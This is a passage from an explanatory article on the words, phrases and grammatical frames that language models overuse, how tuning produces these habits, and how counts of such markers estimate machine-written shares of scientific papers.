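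Whether a model uses templates more often than people do depends strongly on genre, so results from one genre may not hold in another. GPT-4o matched the human rate in film summaries, fell below it in medical reviews and doubled it in summaries of news articles (0.026 per word against 0.013). All nine models that Shaib and colleagues tested exceeded the human rate on news.

Larger models didn't reliably have lower rates. On film summaries, the rate rose from 0.047 in the smallest version of Meta's Llama-2 to 0.123 in the largest. In Alpaca, another model family, it fell slightly as the models grew. These models are all old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

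Other grammatical differences were larger than those Casal and colleagues found. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that the statistician Alex Reinhart and his team gave models extracts from genres such as TV scripts and academic articles, and that the models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The models also used more nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, than people did.

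This is consistent with the finding that verb constructions were broadly alike. "Leaning on his agility" is an optional addition to the sentence about Brian, and a count of the most common constructions can look normal even when a text contains many such additions. The two teams also studied different genres and used different prompts. Machine grammar resembles human grammar in some respects but not others, so anyone building a detector has to know which parts of grammar it will count.

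### What current models overuse

The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a September study by the company Graphite. It matched 10,000 human articles, all published before ChatGPT, with 90,000 machine articles on the same topics. Nine models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families wrote 10,000 articles each.

The study found nearly 13,000 markers, which it calls tells. Each had to meet a minimum frequency and occur at least twice as often in machine text as in human text, after correcting for the amount of text. The total includes single words, short phrases and what Graphite calls frames, which are word patterns with gaps of up to three words. These frames are therefore a looser version of the phrase-frame and exclude longer patterns such as "Firstly ... Secondly ... Finally ...".

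Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, points out that Graphite is a digital marketing agency, and research of this kind is good publicity for it. But the company has released both the marker data and the articles, so a sceptic can recount everything, which few studies in this field allow.

Many of the thirteen thousand markers reflect the same habit, so they give a detector less evidence than thirteen thousand independent markers would. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released a few days after the study, Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) lists "this matters" at 116 times the human rate, "why _ matters" at 92 times and "matters most" at 12 times. A writer who likes telling readers that things matter will produce all three. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would inflate the odds that the text is machine-written,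 as it would for "Firstly" and "Secondly".

Large ratios can also mislead, because they come mainly from frames that are very rare in human text. In Druck's study, Claude Opus 5 uses "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people do. Graphite's published comparison includes a frame only if it appears in at least 120 articles. Suppose the frame appeared in exactly 120 of 10,000 Opus 5 articles, and the human articles contain a similar amount of text. A ratio of 105 would then mean that about one human article in 10,000 used the frame, and a second would roughly halve the ratio. The frame would also be missing from almost 99% of Opus 5's articles, so a detector that relied on it would miss them.

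### Different families, different habits

Druck found that 65% of the markers were unique to one model family. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, favours corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply", which as a group are 12 times as common in its articles as in human ones. Claude Opus 5 favours superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro favours formal transitions such as "furthermore". Of the three, only Gemini's transitions resemble the orderly connectives that Jiang and Hyland found in ChatGPT's essays.

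A list of markers from one model family will therefore work poorly on another, and someone checking an essay rarely knows which chatbot the student might have used. The remaining 35%, about 4,500 markers, belong to at least two families and would be the starting point for a general-purpose detector.

The 65% probably overstates how different the families are. A phrase that one family uses at 2.1 times the human rate and another at 1.9 times counts as unique to the first, although the two rates hardly differ. Comparisons between versions have the same problem, because a phrase can drop off the list after a slight fall in its rate.

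The changes between versions are still large. Of all the markers found in GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor GPT-6 Astra, only 45% appear in both. Because this is a share of the combined list, it understates how much of an older list a detector could still use. Astra has around 3,700 markers and Sol slightly fewer, which implies that they share about 2,300. Roughly three-fifths of a list compiled for Sol would still have worked on Astra, but the list would have missed about two-fifths of Astra's markers.

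The frequency of some phrases changed abruptly between models. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Graphite found that in articles, Claude Opus 5 uses "is genuinely" 26 times as often as the next version, Opus 5.5, while "can help you" is eight times as common in Opus 5.5. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* discusses "genuinely" and "quietly" as recent giveaways, and warns that such signs may stop working within a few months.

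### The famous markers fade first

The best-known markers have weakened the most visibly. Druck followed 11 of them, including "delve" and "landscape", and found that their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. Astra uses the well-known markers 29% less often than the human writers do. A detector built on these markers would treat "delve" as evidence that Astra wrote a text, although the word should slightly lower the odds that it did.

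Em dash use in machine text rose and then fell. Some of the early studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed found fewer dashes in machine text than in human text. Later models used so many that the dash became the popular test for machine writing. GPT-5 used em dashes about 20 times as often as Astra, whose rate is 88% below the human rate, which puts GPT-5 at about 2.4 times the human rate. Opus 5 was close to the human rate, with 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words. Franzen reports 0.015 per 1,000 words for Opus 5.5, or about one em dash in 67,000 words. An unedited text with several em dashes is now more likely to come from a person than from either of the newest models, Astra and Opus 5.5.

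The total number of markers fell only slightly between the last two versions of Claude. Graphite counted 3,746 in Opus 4, 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Astra has slightly more than Sol. Markers are still common, but the counts have to be kept up to date.

### Are models getting closer to human prose?

Graphite's results depend on the measure. Word divergence, shown in the table below, compares how often two collections use each single word, and a lower figure means a closer match. Anthropic uses "mannered prose" to mean metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement. The human articles score 6.65 for it.

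| Model | Word divergence from people | Mannered prose | Markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 | 2,666 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 | 2,548 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 | about 3,700 |

Of the three models, Astra is the closest to people in mannered prose but the furthest from them in word choice. Its word choice also moved further from people's compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a divergence of 0.101. The mannered-prose scores call for a little caution because Claude Opus 5 assigned them and was partly judging its own writing.

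Opus 5.5 can move 19% closer to people in overall word use while keeping almost all its markers because common words such as "the", "of" and "is" make up a large part of any text and so weigh heavily in the divergence. A phrase that occurs once in 50 articles barely affects the divergence, even if people never use the phrase, though readers probably notice it more than differences in common words.

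In July 2026 The Economist compared models' writing with its own articles and found that the models were getting closer to human prose. Graphite's divergence figures show the same trend for Claude but not for GPT. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since OpenAI didn't release Astra until September. But differences in genre, prompt or human baseline could each produce the same disagreement, even if both studies counted correctly.

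Genre alone can reverse a result, as GPT-4o's templates did. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, provides a newer example with "not X but Y" and its relatives, including the version split over two sentences. Boggia prompted three sizes of Claude for short texts in several genres and counted the pattern per 10,000 words:

| Genre | People | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
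| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Claude used the pattern about twice as often as people in speeches and about a sixth as often in informal answers. Human essays used it about seven times as often as human journalism. The samples are small, and Boggia acknowledges that neither of the two largest differences would remain significant after a correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches and essays are also old, with Lincoln and John Stuart Mill among the authors, so their age may explain part of the gap.

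The counts may also include many false matches. In a check on Italian texts, 82% of the hits in Boggia's search were genuine in machine text but only 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" mostly occurred together for other reasons. If the same were true of English, the machine rate in journalism would be about four times the human rate, not roughly equal to it, and most of the difference in informal answers would disappear. Nobody knows whether it is true of English, so the table is evidence that genre matters, but its individual ratios are provisional.

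A model's style depends partly on the text in its prompt. Franzen reports that Graphite gave every model one fixed prompt, which didn't ask for an imitation of human authors or tell the models to avoid known markers. This measures a default style. Reinhart's team, like Milička and colleagues when they built their corpus, supplied an extract of human writing, which gives the model a style to follow. A newer model that is better at following a style could write more like people when given an extract, even as its default style moved further from theirs. A study that used only one kind of prompt would miss one of these changes.

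The human baselines differ, since The Economist edits its articles into a uniform house style and Graphite's human articles come from the open web. A model whose prose became drier and more exact could move closer to the magazine's style and further from that of the average web page. A finding that a model writes more like humans applies only to the humans it was compared with, so a detector for student essays requires a comparison with students' writing.

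Human writing also changes. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research led by Hiromu Yakura at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. After ChatGPT's release, words it overused, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", became more common in conversational podcasts and academic YouTube talks, where speakers presumably chose their own words. Graphite's human articles all predate ChatGPT, which keeps machine text out of the human sample but also leaves out any habits people have picked up since. If people now use a word twice as often as before, a machine-to-human ratio of 4 against the old articles would be only 2 against new ones.

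## Why language models favour certain frames

The frames a model overuses change when its maker releases a new version, so the cause of the overuse must also be able to change between versions. Companies build a chatbot in two main stages, first training a base model on human writing and then tuning it. The model learns the frames in the first stage, but most of the evidence suggests that the second stage causes the overuse. However, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) also listed other possible causes, including the training algorithm and the settings that control how a model picks its words.

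### Human writing supplies the frames

A base model predicts the next word best when the probability it gives each continuation is about how often that continuation appears in the same context in the training text. If people follow "on the other" with "hand" nine times out of ten, a well-trained base model will give "hand" a probability of about 90%. The model therefore learns every common frame, but nothing in this training makes it use any of them much more often than the people who wrote the text did.

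Shaib and colleagues used OLMo, a model whose training data is public, to check where templates come from. They found 75% of the model's templates among the most common part-of-speech sequences in that data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a sequence that recurs in one collection of English is likely to be common in others. The earliest saved version of the model also predicted the templates much better than other sequences. Despite the caveat about the gap, the results make it unlikely that tuning introduced most of the templates.

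How often a model repeats a frame also depends on its settings. A chatbot normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest one. At a temperature of zero it always takes the likeliest word, so the most common frame becomes the only one it uses. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text matched human style very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at zero. Changing the settings made little difference to the tuned version of OLMo, however, because the narrowing was in the model itself. Shaib and colleagues found that between 96% and 98% of its film summaries contained a common template whichever settings they tried.

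### How ratings narrow the choice

Tuning usually begins with supervised tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Next comes preference training, in which people or a program choose the better of two answers and the model learns to make answers like the chosen one more probable. Many companies also train a reward model, a program that predicts these choices, so that people don't have to judge every answer.

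Training on human ratings can favour a frame even if raters don't especially like it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A conventional opening may therefore have a small advantage just because it is conventional. Reward models can increase that advantage, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the usual training magnifies subtle accidental patterns in the rating data.

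Suppose a base model opens its essays in five ways, each 20% of the time, and one of them is "In today's world". Suppose also that raters pick an essay with this opening over an otherwise equal essay 55% of the time, and have no preference among the other four openings. Finally, assume each round of training multiplies the odds of the favoured opening by 55/45, or about 1.22.

| Rounds of training | Essays that open with "In today's world" |
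| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 99% |

Raters preferred this opening 55% of the time, but the final model almost always uses it. This is because training rewards the answer that raters are more likely to prefer, which is the same one every time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how far this can go. Preference training includes a penalty, with a strength called β, for moving away from the model's starting point. If raters prefer one of two answers with probability p, the best possible result of the training is, in terms of odds,

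final odds = initial odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is 10 to 100, equivalent to 10 to 100 rounds in the invented example. At β = 0.1, an 80% preference for one of two equally common answers gives that answer a 99.9999% chance.

The formula describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Raters also judge whole answers, so larger differences between answers can obscure an opening's small advantage. If raters split evenly, the multiplier is 1 and the opening keeps its original share.

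Supervised tuning can also narrow a model's output. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a later OLMo model, through each stage of its training. They drew 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One version, trained on examples from only two other language models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised tuning and another 4% in preference training. A second version, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38% and then 23%. Versions that skipped both steps kept 93%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarises some earlier research that attributed the loss to preference training alone. The Olmo results suggest that the choice of examples matters about as much. Examples written by other models can also pass on those models' habits.

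Karouzos and colleagues found that answers became less varied in meaning but often more varied in wording. On story prompts, their score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one version, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found instead that newer tuned models used less varied words and grammar than older models when writing news. Neither result shows what happens to frames, because a frame takes up only a few words of each answer and can become fifty times as common while the overall variety of wording rises. Finding out requires counting particular words and frames before and after tuning.

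### Base and tuned models side by side

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model from Meta, and compared the continuations. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 uses per million words in the base model's text to 119.2 in the tuned model's, and "secondly" rose from 6.1 to 103.4. Both words belong to a standard example of a text frame. The base model wrote "firstly" only about five times, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance can't explain a rise to roughly 260 uses in the tuned model.

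The tuned model's word choices also moved away from those of the human authors. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that it used significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

To test whether raters were responsible, Juzek and Ward generated many versions of the same abstracts and paired the versions with the most suspect words with those that had the fewest. They recruited participants from countries like those where technology companies often hire raters. The participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. That small preference could be enough, because under Slocum and colleagues' formula it would turn an even split between two variants into 72% to 28% at β = 0.1, and make the preferred one nearly certain at β = 0.01.

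However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. The main test treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from only 30 pairs and each participant rated up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward report that a second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, confirmed the result. But the figure they give is for a comparison of 52.4% with zero, when it should be with 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The change in Llama's vocabulary is well established, but the explanation that raters liked those words is plausible but unproven. The comparison also covers all of Llama's tuning, so some of the change may come from the supervised part.

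Grammar changes in the same direction. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) tested models including base and tuned versions of Llama 3, giving each about 500 words of a human text to continue. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the tuned models produced the dense, noun-heavy style. Vocabulary differed too. GPT-4o, which is tuned, used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, at 155 times the human rate. The smaller base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because a single text repeated it 308 times, and a list of markers for that model would consist mostly of similar accidents.

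Base models still differ from people, though. One of Reinhart and colleagues' simpler classifiers, which used 66 grammatical and stylistic features, distinguished each tuned model from human writers with well over 90% accuracy. Its accuracy for the base models was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also found that a base model, a version of Llama 3.1, matched human style best overall.

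Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, put the question to GPTZero and Pangram, two commercial learned detectors that schools and universities use. They took the first sentence of 256 human-written passages, had the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B continue each one, and submitted only the continuations. The detectors gave these average probabilities that the text was human:

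| Detector | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

Both columns contain only machine-written text, and the two versions of the model share the same first stage of training, so the difference must come from the tuning or from how the tuned version handles the task. A base model continues text by default, whereas a tuned model is trained to respond to requests. This mismatch probably explains some of the gap, but it would be surprising if it explained the gap for "firstly". It also affects the comparisons by Juzek and Ward and by Reinhart and colleagues.

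Because these detectors are learned, their scores can't show how much of the difference is due to frames. The scores may also reflect the detectors' training data. A detector trained mainly on chatbot text would have had little chance to learn what a base model's writing looks like.

### One habit traced to its source

Outsiders can rarely connect a verbal habit to a particular training decision, because companies don't publish the details. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare inside account. After the company released GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

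OpenAI then examined the rewards from training. The reward for the Nerdy personality was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it also scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the model's rewarded answers contained goblins, some of its answers became examples for later supervised tuning, and the next model mentioned goblins more readily. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

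OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins. This is the company's own account, and it concerns a single word, which is simpler than a frame. But it documents each step by which a small, accidental reward can become a habit across a whole product, and the same steps would work for a frame such as "it's important to note that".

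### The signature of a recipe

A training recipe is the combination of examples, ratings, rewards and settings that turns a base model into a chatbot. If the recipe causes the overuse of certain frames, then a list of those frames detects the recipe. The list is a poor test for machine authorship in general, because base models also produce machine-written text but mostly don't overuse these frames. A company that changes its recipe can remove a marker, deliberately or by accident, and the text will still be machine-written.

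Different tuning methods can push the same habit in opposite directions. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve tuned models for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the two Llama models used none. The base version of one of those Llama models used four in about 8,200 words, so Meta's tuning seems to have removed a slight habit that OpenAI's may have strengthened. The samples are small, and OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4.1 to compare with the tuned one.

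Removing markers on purpose is also fairly easy. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compiled lists of 2,000 to 8,000 words and phrases that Google's Gemma 3 12B overused in fiction. They then trained the model so that, wherever it had begun one of these, that beginning became less probable and several sensible alternatives became more probable. The listed phrases became 83% to 92% rarer, and the quality of the writing stayed within 1% of the original. Slocum and colleagues changed preference training so that one setting controls how varied the answers are and another controls how far the model moves from its starting point. In theory, a 55% preference can then stay close to 55%, but quality fell when they pushed variety too far, and a compromise worked best.

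Every training recipe so far seems to have left models with some habit, which supports the case for frame counting. Paech and colleagues found that overused phrases cluster by model family. Their suppression figure covers only the phrases on their list, so the models may have begun to overuse some of the alternatives. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six recent models imitate the styles of individual reviewers. On a plot of writing style, each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster.

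Someone who knows which model to look for, and has plenty of recent text from it, can probably find a habit to count. A fixed list is still unreliable, because the next model may be trained differently and have a different habit. That habit may not be a frame, and it may show up only across hundreds of texts, as the clusters did. The record is also too short to show that such habits are inevitable. It covers a few years and a handful of companies using similar methods, most of which had little reason to remove their models' markers until readers began to complain.

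Xu and colleagues leave open whether tuning must leave detectable traces or whether better training could avoid them. Results from base models offer some support for each answer. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier could still tell base-model text from human writing about three times in four, but GPTZero and Pangram almost always classified such text as human.

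## Estimating machine use across a collection of texts

Formulaic frames are weak evidence about whether a model wrote a particular paper, but counting them across thousands of papers can give a good estimate of the share that models wrote. Even a frame too rare to identify one machine-written paper can show up in such a count. A journal editor could estimate the share for last year's papers this way without knowing which ones models wrote.

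The estimate treats the collection as a mixture of human and machine texts. If a is the machine share, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × human rate + a × machine rate

which rearranges to

a = (observed rate − human rate) / (machine rate − human rate)

In an invented example, a frame occurs in 6% of human papers, 30% of machine papers and 8.4% of a collection. Then a, the share of machine papers in the collection, is (8.4 − 6)/(30 − 6), or 10%. If the collection has 10,000 papers, 840 contain the frame, of which people wrote 540 and machines 300. The 10% estimate is correct, but the frame can't reliably identify individual machine papers, because most papers that contain it are human and 700 of the 1,000 machine papers don't contain it.

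The estimate needs a large collection. The 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points either way with 10,000 papers, but about 23 points with 100, so a teacher can't learn much about one class this way. The editor also can't estimate machine use by counting every paper that contains the frame, because that would give a figure of 6% for a collection with no machine use.

### Peer reviews and scientific papers

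Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied a mixture model to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference. Their human sample consisted of reviews from before ChatGPT. For the machine sample, they gave a model the papers and the reviewers' instructions. They then worked out how often each adjective occurs in human and in machine sentences, and multiplied these rates to get the probability of a sentence x under each source, P(x) for people and Q(x) for machines. The estimate is the value of a that maximises

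Σ log((1 − a) P(x) + a Q(x))

over all the sentences. This is the same mixture as before, with every adjective serving as a weak marker.

Multiplying the rates assumes that adjectives occur independently, which isn't true. To see whether this mattered, Liang and colleagues mixed older human reviews with known amounts of machine text, from 0% to 25%. Their estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. They also tried detectors that judge texts one at a time, and the best of these was off by up to 11.2 points.

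| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robotics) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | no data | 16.9% |

The figures are estimated shares of sentences that a model substantially changed. Those in the middle column should be zero, so they show how much machine use the method reports when there is none. Reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals showed no significant rise. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of human reviews, the estimate hardly moved. When ChatGPT expanded a reviewer's outline into full prose, the method counted the result as machine text, so it would also count a review in which the reviewer supplied every opinion and left only the wording to ChatGPT.

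*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much the same team, covered 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. It estimated machine use at the end of that period in 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts, 8.9% in the *Nature* journals and 7.7% in mathematics. The estimates for November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, were between 2.4% and 3.4%. Measured from each group's November 2022 estimate, the rise was 5.5 points for the *Nature* journals and 5.2 for mathematics, which reduces the gap between them from 1.2 points to 0.3.

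### Excess words

Making a sample of machine-written text requires guessing which models and prompts people use. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) avoids this guess by comparing recent abstracts with earlier ones. The study covers 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and uses each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project what share of 2024 abstracts would have contained it without language models. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. If language models caused the whole excess, they were used on at least 5.2% of abstracts, and the true figure could be higher because models also produce abstracts without the word.

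Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a list raises the lower bound. Ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. They found that vocabulary had also shifted during the Covid pandemic, but almost all of those new words were about the subject, such as "lockdown", while almost all of the 2024 words were matters of style.

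That figure is now history. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.19 million full papers and tightened the bound. Projections put "these" in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The extra 17 points can only have come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so models must have worked on at least 17/67 of them, or 25%. In general,

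a ≥ (observed rate − human rate) / (1 − human rate)

This is the mixture formula with the machine rate set to its maximum, 100%. With a long enough word list, almost every paper that a model worked on contains at least one of the words, so the bound should be close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues put it at 77% of papers for all of 2025 and 89% for December.

Those percentages count a paper if a model helped with any part of it. In random passages of 255 words, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The figures can't be compared directly with Liang's shares of sentences, and they don't mean that models wrote most of the text.

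These estimates are also sensitive to the projected human rate, because most papers contained one of the listed words before ChatGPT existed. One list of 251 words, which Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, matched 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. Their estimate from this list is 68%, which implies a projection that about 84% of papers would have matched without machine use. If that rate had been 90%, the same formula would give 50%. They cite a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of respondents used models for writing assistance, so very high use is plausible, but the second digit of the 89% estimate is unreliable.

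The most recent figures are for Korean and come from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026), which analysed nearly 400,000 abstracts up to August 2026. For 2026, the lower bound on the share of abstracts with machine use was 16.1% using the best single word, 33.0% using a set of words, and 72.1% using Holzwarth's formula. These results are consistent, since a true share of 72.1% or more would satisfy all three bounds.

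### Counting frames instead of words

These studies mostly count single words, so their success doesn't show that text frames would work as well. The same mixture formula applies to both, and some frames have changed enough in frequency to be useful. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found "rather than" 0.134 times per 1,000 words in language-processing papers from 2019 and 0.993 times in those from 2026. The phrase was even more frequent in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts.

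Frames would give weaker lower bounds on machine use than common words do. If models put a frame in 5% of their texts, its observed rate can't rise by more than 5 points, even if models write everything. In Korean, the frame "beyond a mere X" went from 0.12% of abstracts in 2019 to 4.93% in 2026, 61 times the projected rate. Lee's best single word, a verb meaning "suggest", reached only four times its projected rate. But the verb supports a lower bound of 16.1% and the frame only 4.8%, because the verb is much more common.

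Rare phrases also give noisier estimates. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the English machine texts that Milička and colleagues collected and 7 times per million in the matching human corpus. A collection with 10% machine text should therefore contain it about 28 times per million words. In a million words, chance alone would move the estimated share of machine text by up to about 5 percentage points either way. In 100,000 words, the phrase would occur about three times, too few for any estimate.

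The remedy is to count texts that contain at least one of many frames, as Kobak and colleagues did with words. A text with frames that occur together, such as "Firstly" and "Secondly", then counts only once.

False matches are harder to remove. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked 20 matches for the pattern "X, not Y" from 2019 and 20 from 2026. Only 35% of the 2019 matches were genuine, compared with 75% of the 2026 matches, partly because the older text came from PDF files. A raw count would therefore understate how much more common the pattern had become, a problem that rarely affects counts of single words.

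### Is the human rate stable?

If people began using the invented frame in 8.4% of their papers instead of 6%, the formula would give an estimate of 10% machine use for a collection with none. The human rate can drift because people pick up a model's phrasing, or because the field changes for other reasons. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for projecting old trends forward. It examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends continued, apart from shifts in some words. But a projection becomes less reliable with every year since 2022.

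The human rate also varies between groups of writers. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, built one reference sample from 18 country groups and 13 fields. They then used a mixture model like Liang's to estimate machine use in papers from 2021, when there should have been almost none. The average estimate was 4.4%. It was at most about 1% for Russia, 9% for the United States, and 17% for economics and for the humanities, so comparing departments this way would have wrongly singled out those two fields. Giving each country and field its own reference sample left the average about the same but cut the standard deviation from 5.2 points to 1.6.

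Changes in convention distort counts of frames more than counts of nouns, though changes in topic distort them less. Lee's first attempt found a 33-fold excess of "conclusion and suggestions" in a year before ChatGPT, because some journals had begun requiring labelled sections. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) repeated a single-word analysis of language-processing papers using five-word sequences. Many of the sequences reflected the same change in style as the single words, but "name or uniquely identify individual" had probably spread because of a checklist that authors must complete.

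### When the machine rate changes

The machine rate is at least as uncertain. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35% because they used different models and prompts to make their machine samples. The rate also depends on what people ask a model to do. In Lee's tests, a model used the verb for "suggest" in 27% of the abstracts it drafted from titles. When two models polished existing abstracts, the verb's rate rose only from 9% to 10% or 11%, so counting that verb would barely detect polishing.

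Writers can also lower the machine rate by telling the model to vary its frames or by changing them afterwards. In the invented example, suppose that true machine use stays at 10% but the analyst goes on assuming a machine rate of 30%:

| True machine rate | Observed rate | Estimated machine use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 8.4% | 10% |
| 12% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| 6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 5.6% | −1.7% |

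At a machine rate of 12%, the estimate misses three-quarters of the machine use. If the machine rate falls below the human rate, as it has for some well-known markers in the newest models, the estimate becomes negative. An analyst who knew the new rate could correct the estimate to 10%, but the margin of error for 10,000 papers would grow from 2.3 percentage points to about 8 because the human and machine rates are so close.

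New models have already had this effect in Korean. A 2024 model used the verb for "contribute" in 77% of the abstracts it drafted, while two 2026 models used it in at most 6%. The share of published abstracts containing the verb fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026. Applying the 77% rate to both years would suggest that machine use fell from about 10% to about 4%, but Lee's lower bound on machine use, based on a set of words, rose from 20.6% to 33.0% over the same period. The frame "important role" appeared in 1.1% of abstracts in 2019, 2.7% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2026.

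A search for excess words or frames can work again if machine writers all switch to the same substitute. In the invented example, the frame's rate in machine papers fell by 18 points. If one new frame replaces it entirely, that frame's rate in the whole collection rises by 1.8 points, which is easy to detect in 10,000 papers. If the 18 points are spread evenly over 20 substitutes, each rises by only 0.09 points, which is less than the chance variation for a frame that people already use in 6% of papers.

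Varying the frames can't turn a lower bound into an overestimate, but it can make the bound nearly useless. With a machine rate of 12%, the observed rate is 0.6 points above the human rate, which shows only that machines wrote at least 0.6% of the papers. The bound can be too high when the true human rate is higher than the analyst assumes, because part of the excess then comes from human-written papers. This can happen if people's habits have changed, journals have new rules or the sample includes different fields.

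An estimate that relies on an assumed machine rate can be too high even when the human rate is right, so it isn't a lower bound. If machines wrote 10% of the papers and used the frame in 40% of those, the observed rate would be 9.4%, and an analyst who assumed a machine rate of 30% would report 14% machine use.

Choosing words for their large excess inflates a bound, just as it inflates the results from a frame list. Lee ran the method on years before ChatGPT and found apparent machine use of up to 2.2% from the best single word and up to 2.9% from a set of words. A bound of 33% is far above that level, but a bound of 2% or 3% from a few frames would not be evidence that anyone had used a model.

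## Why varying the frames defeats a frame-based detector

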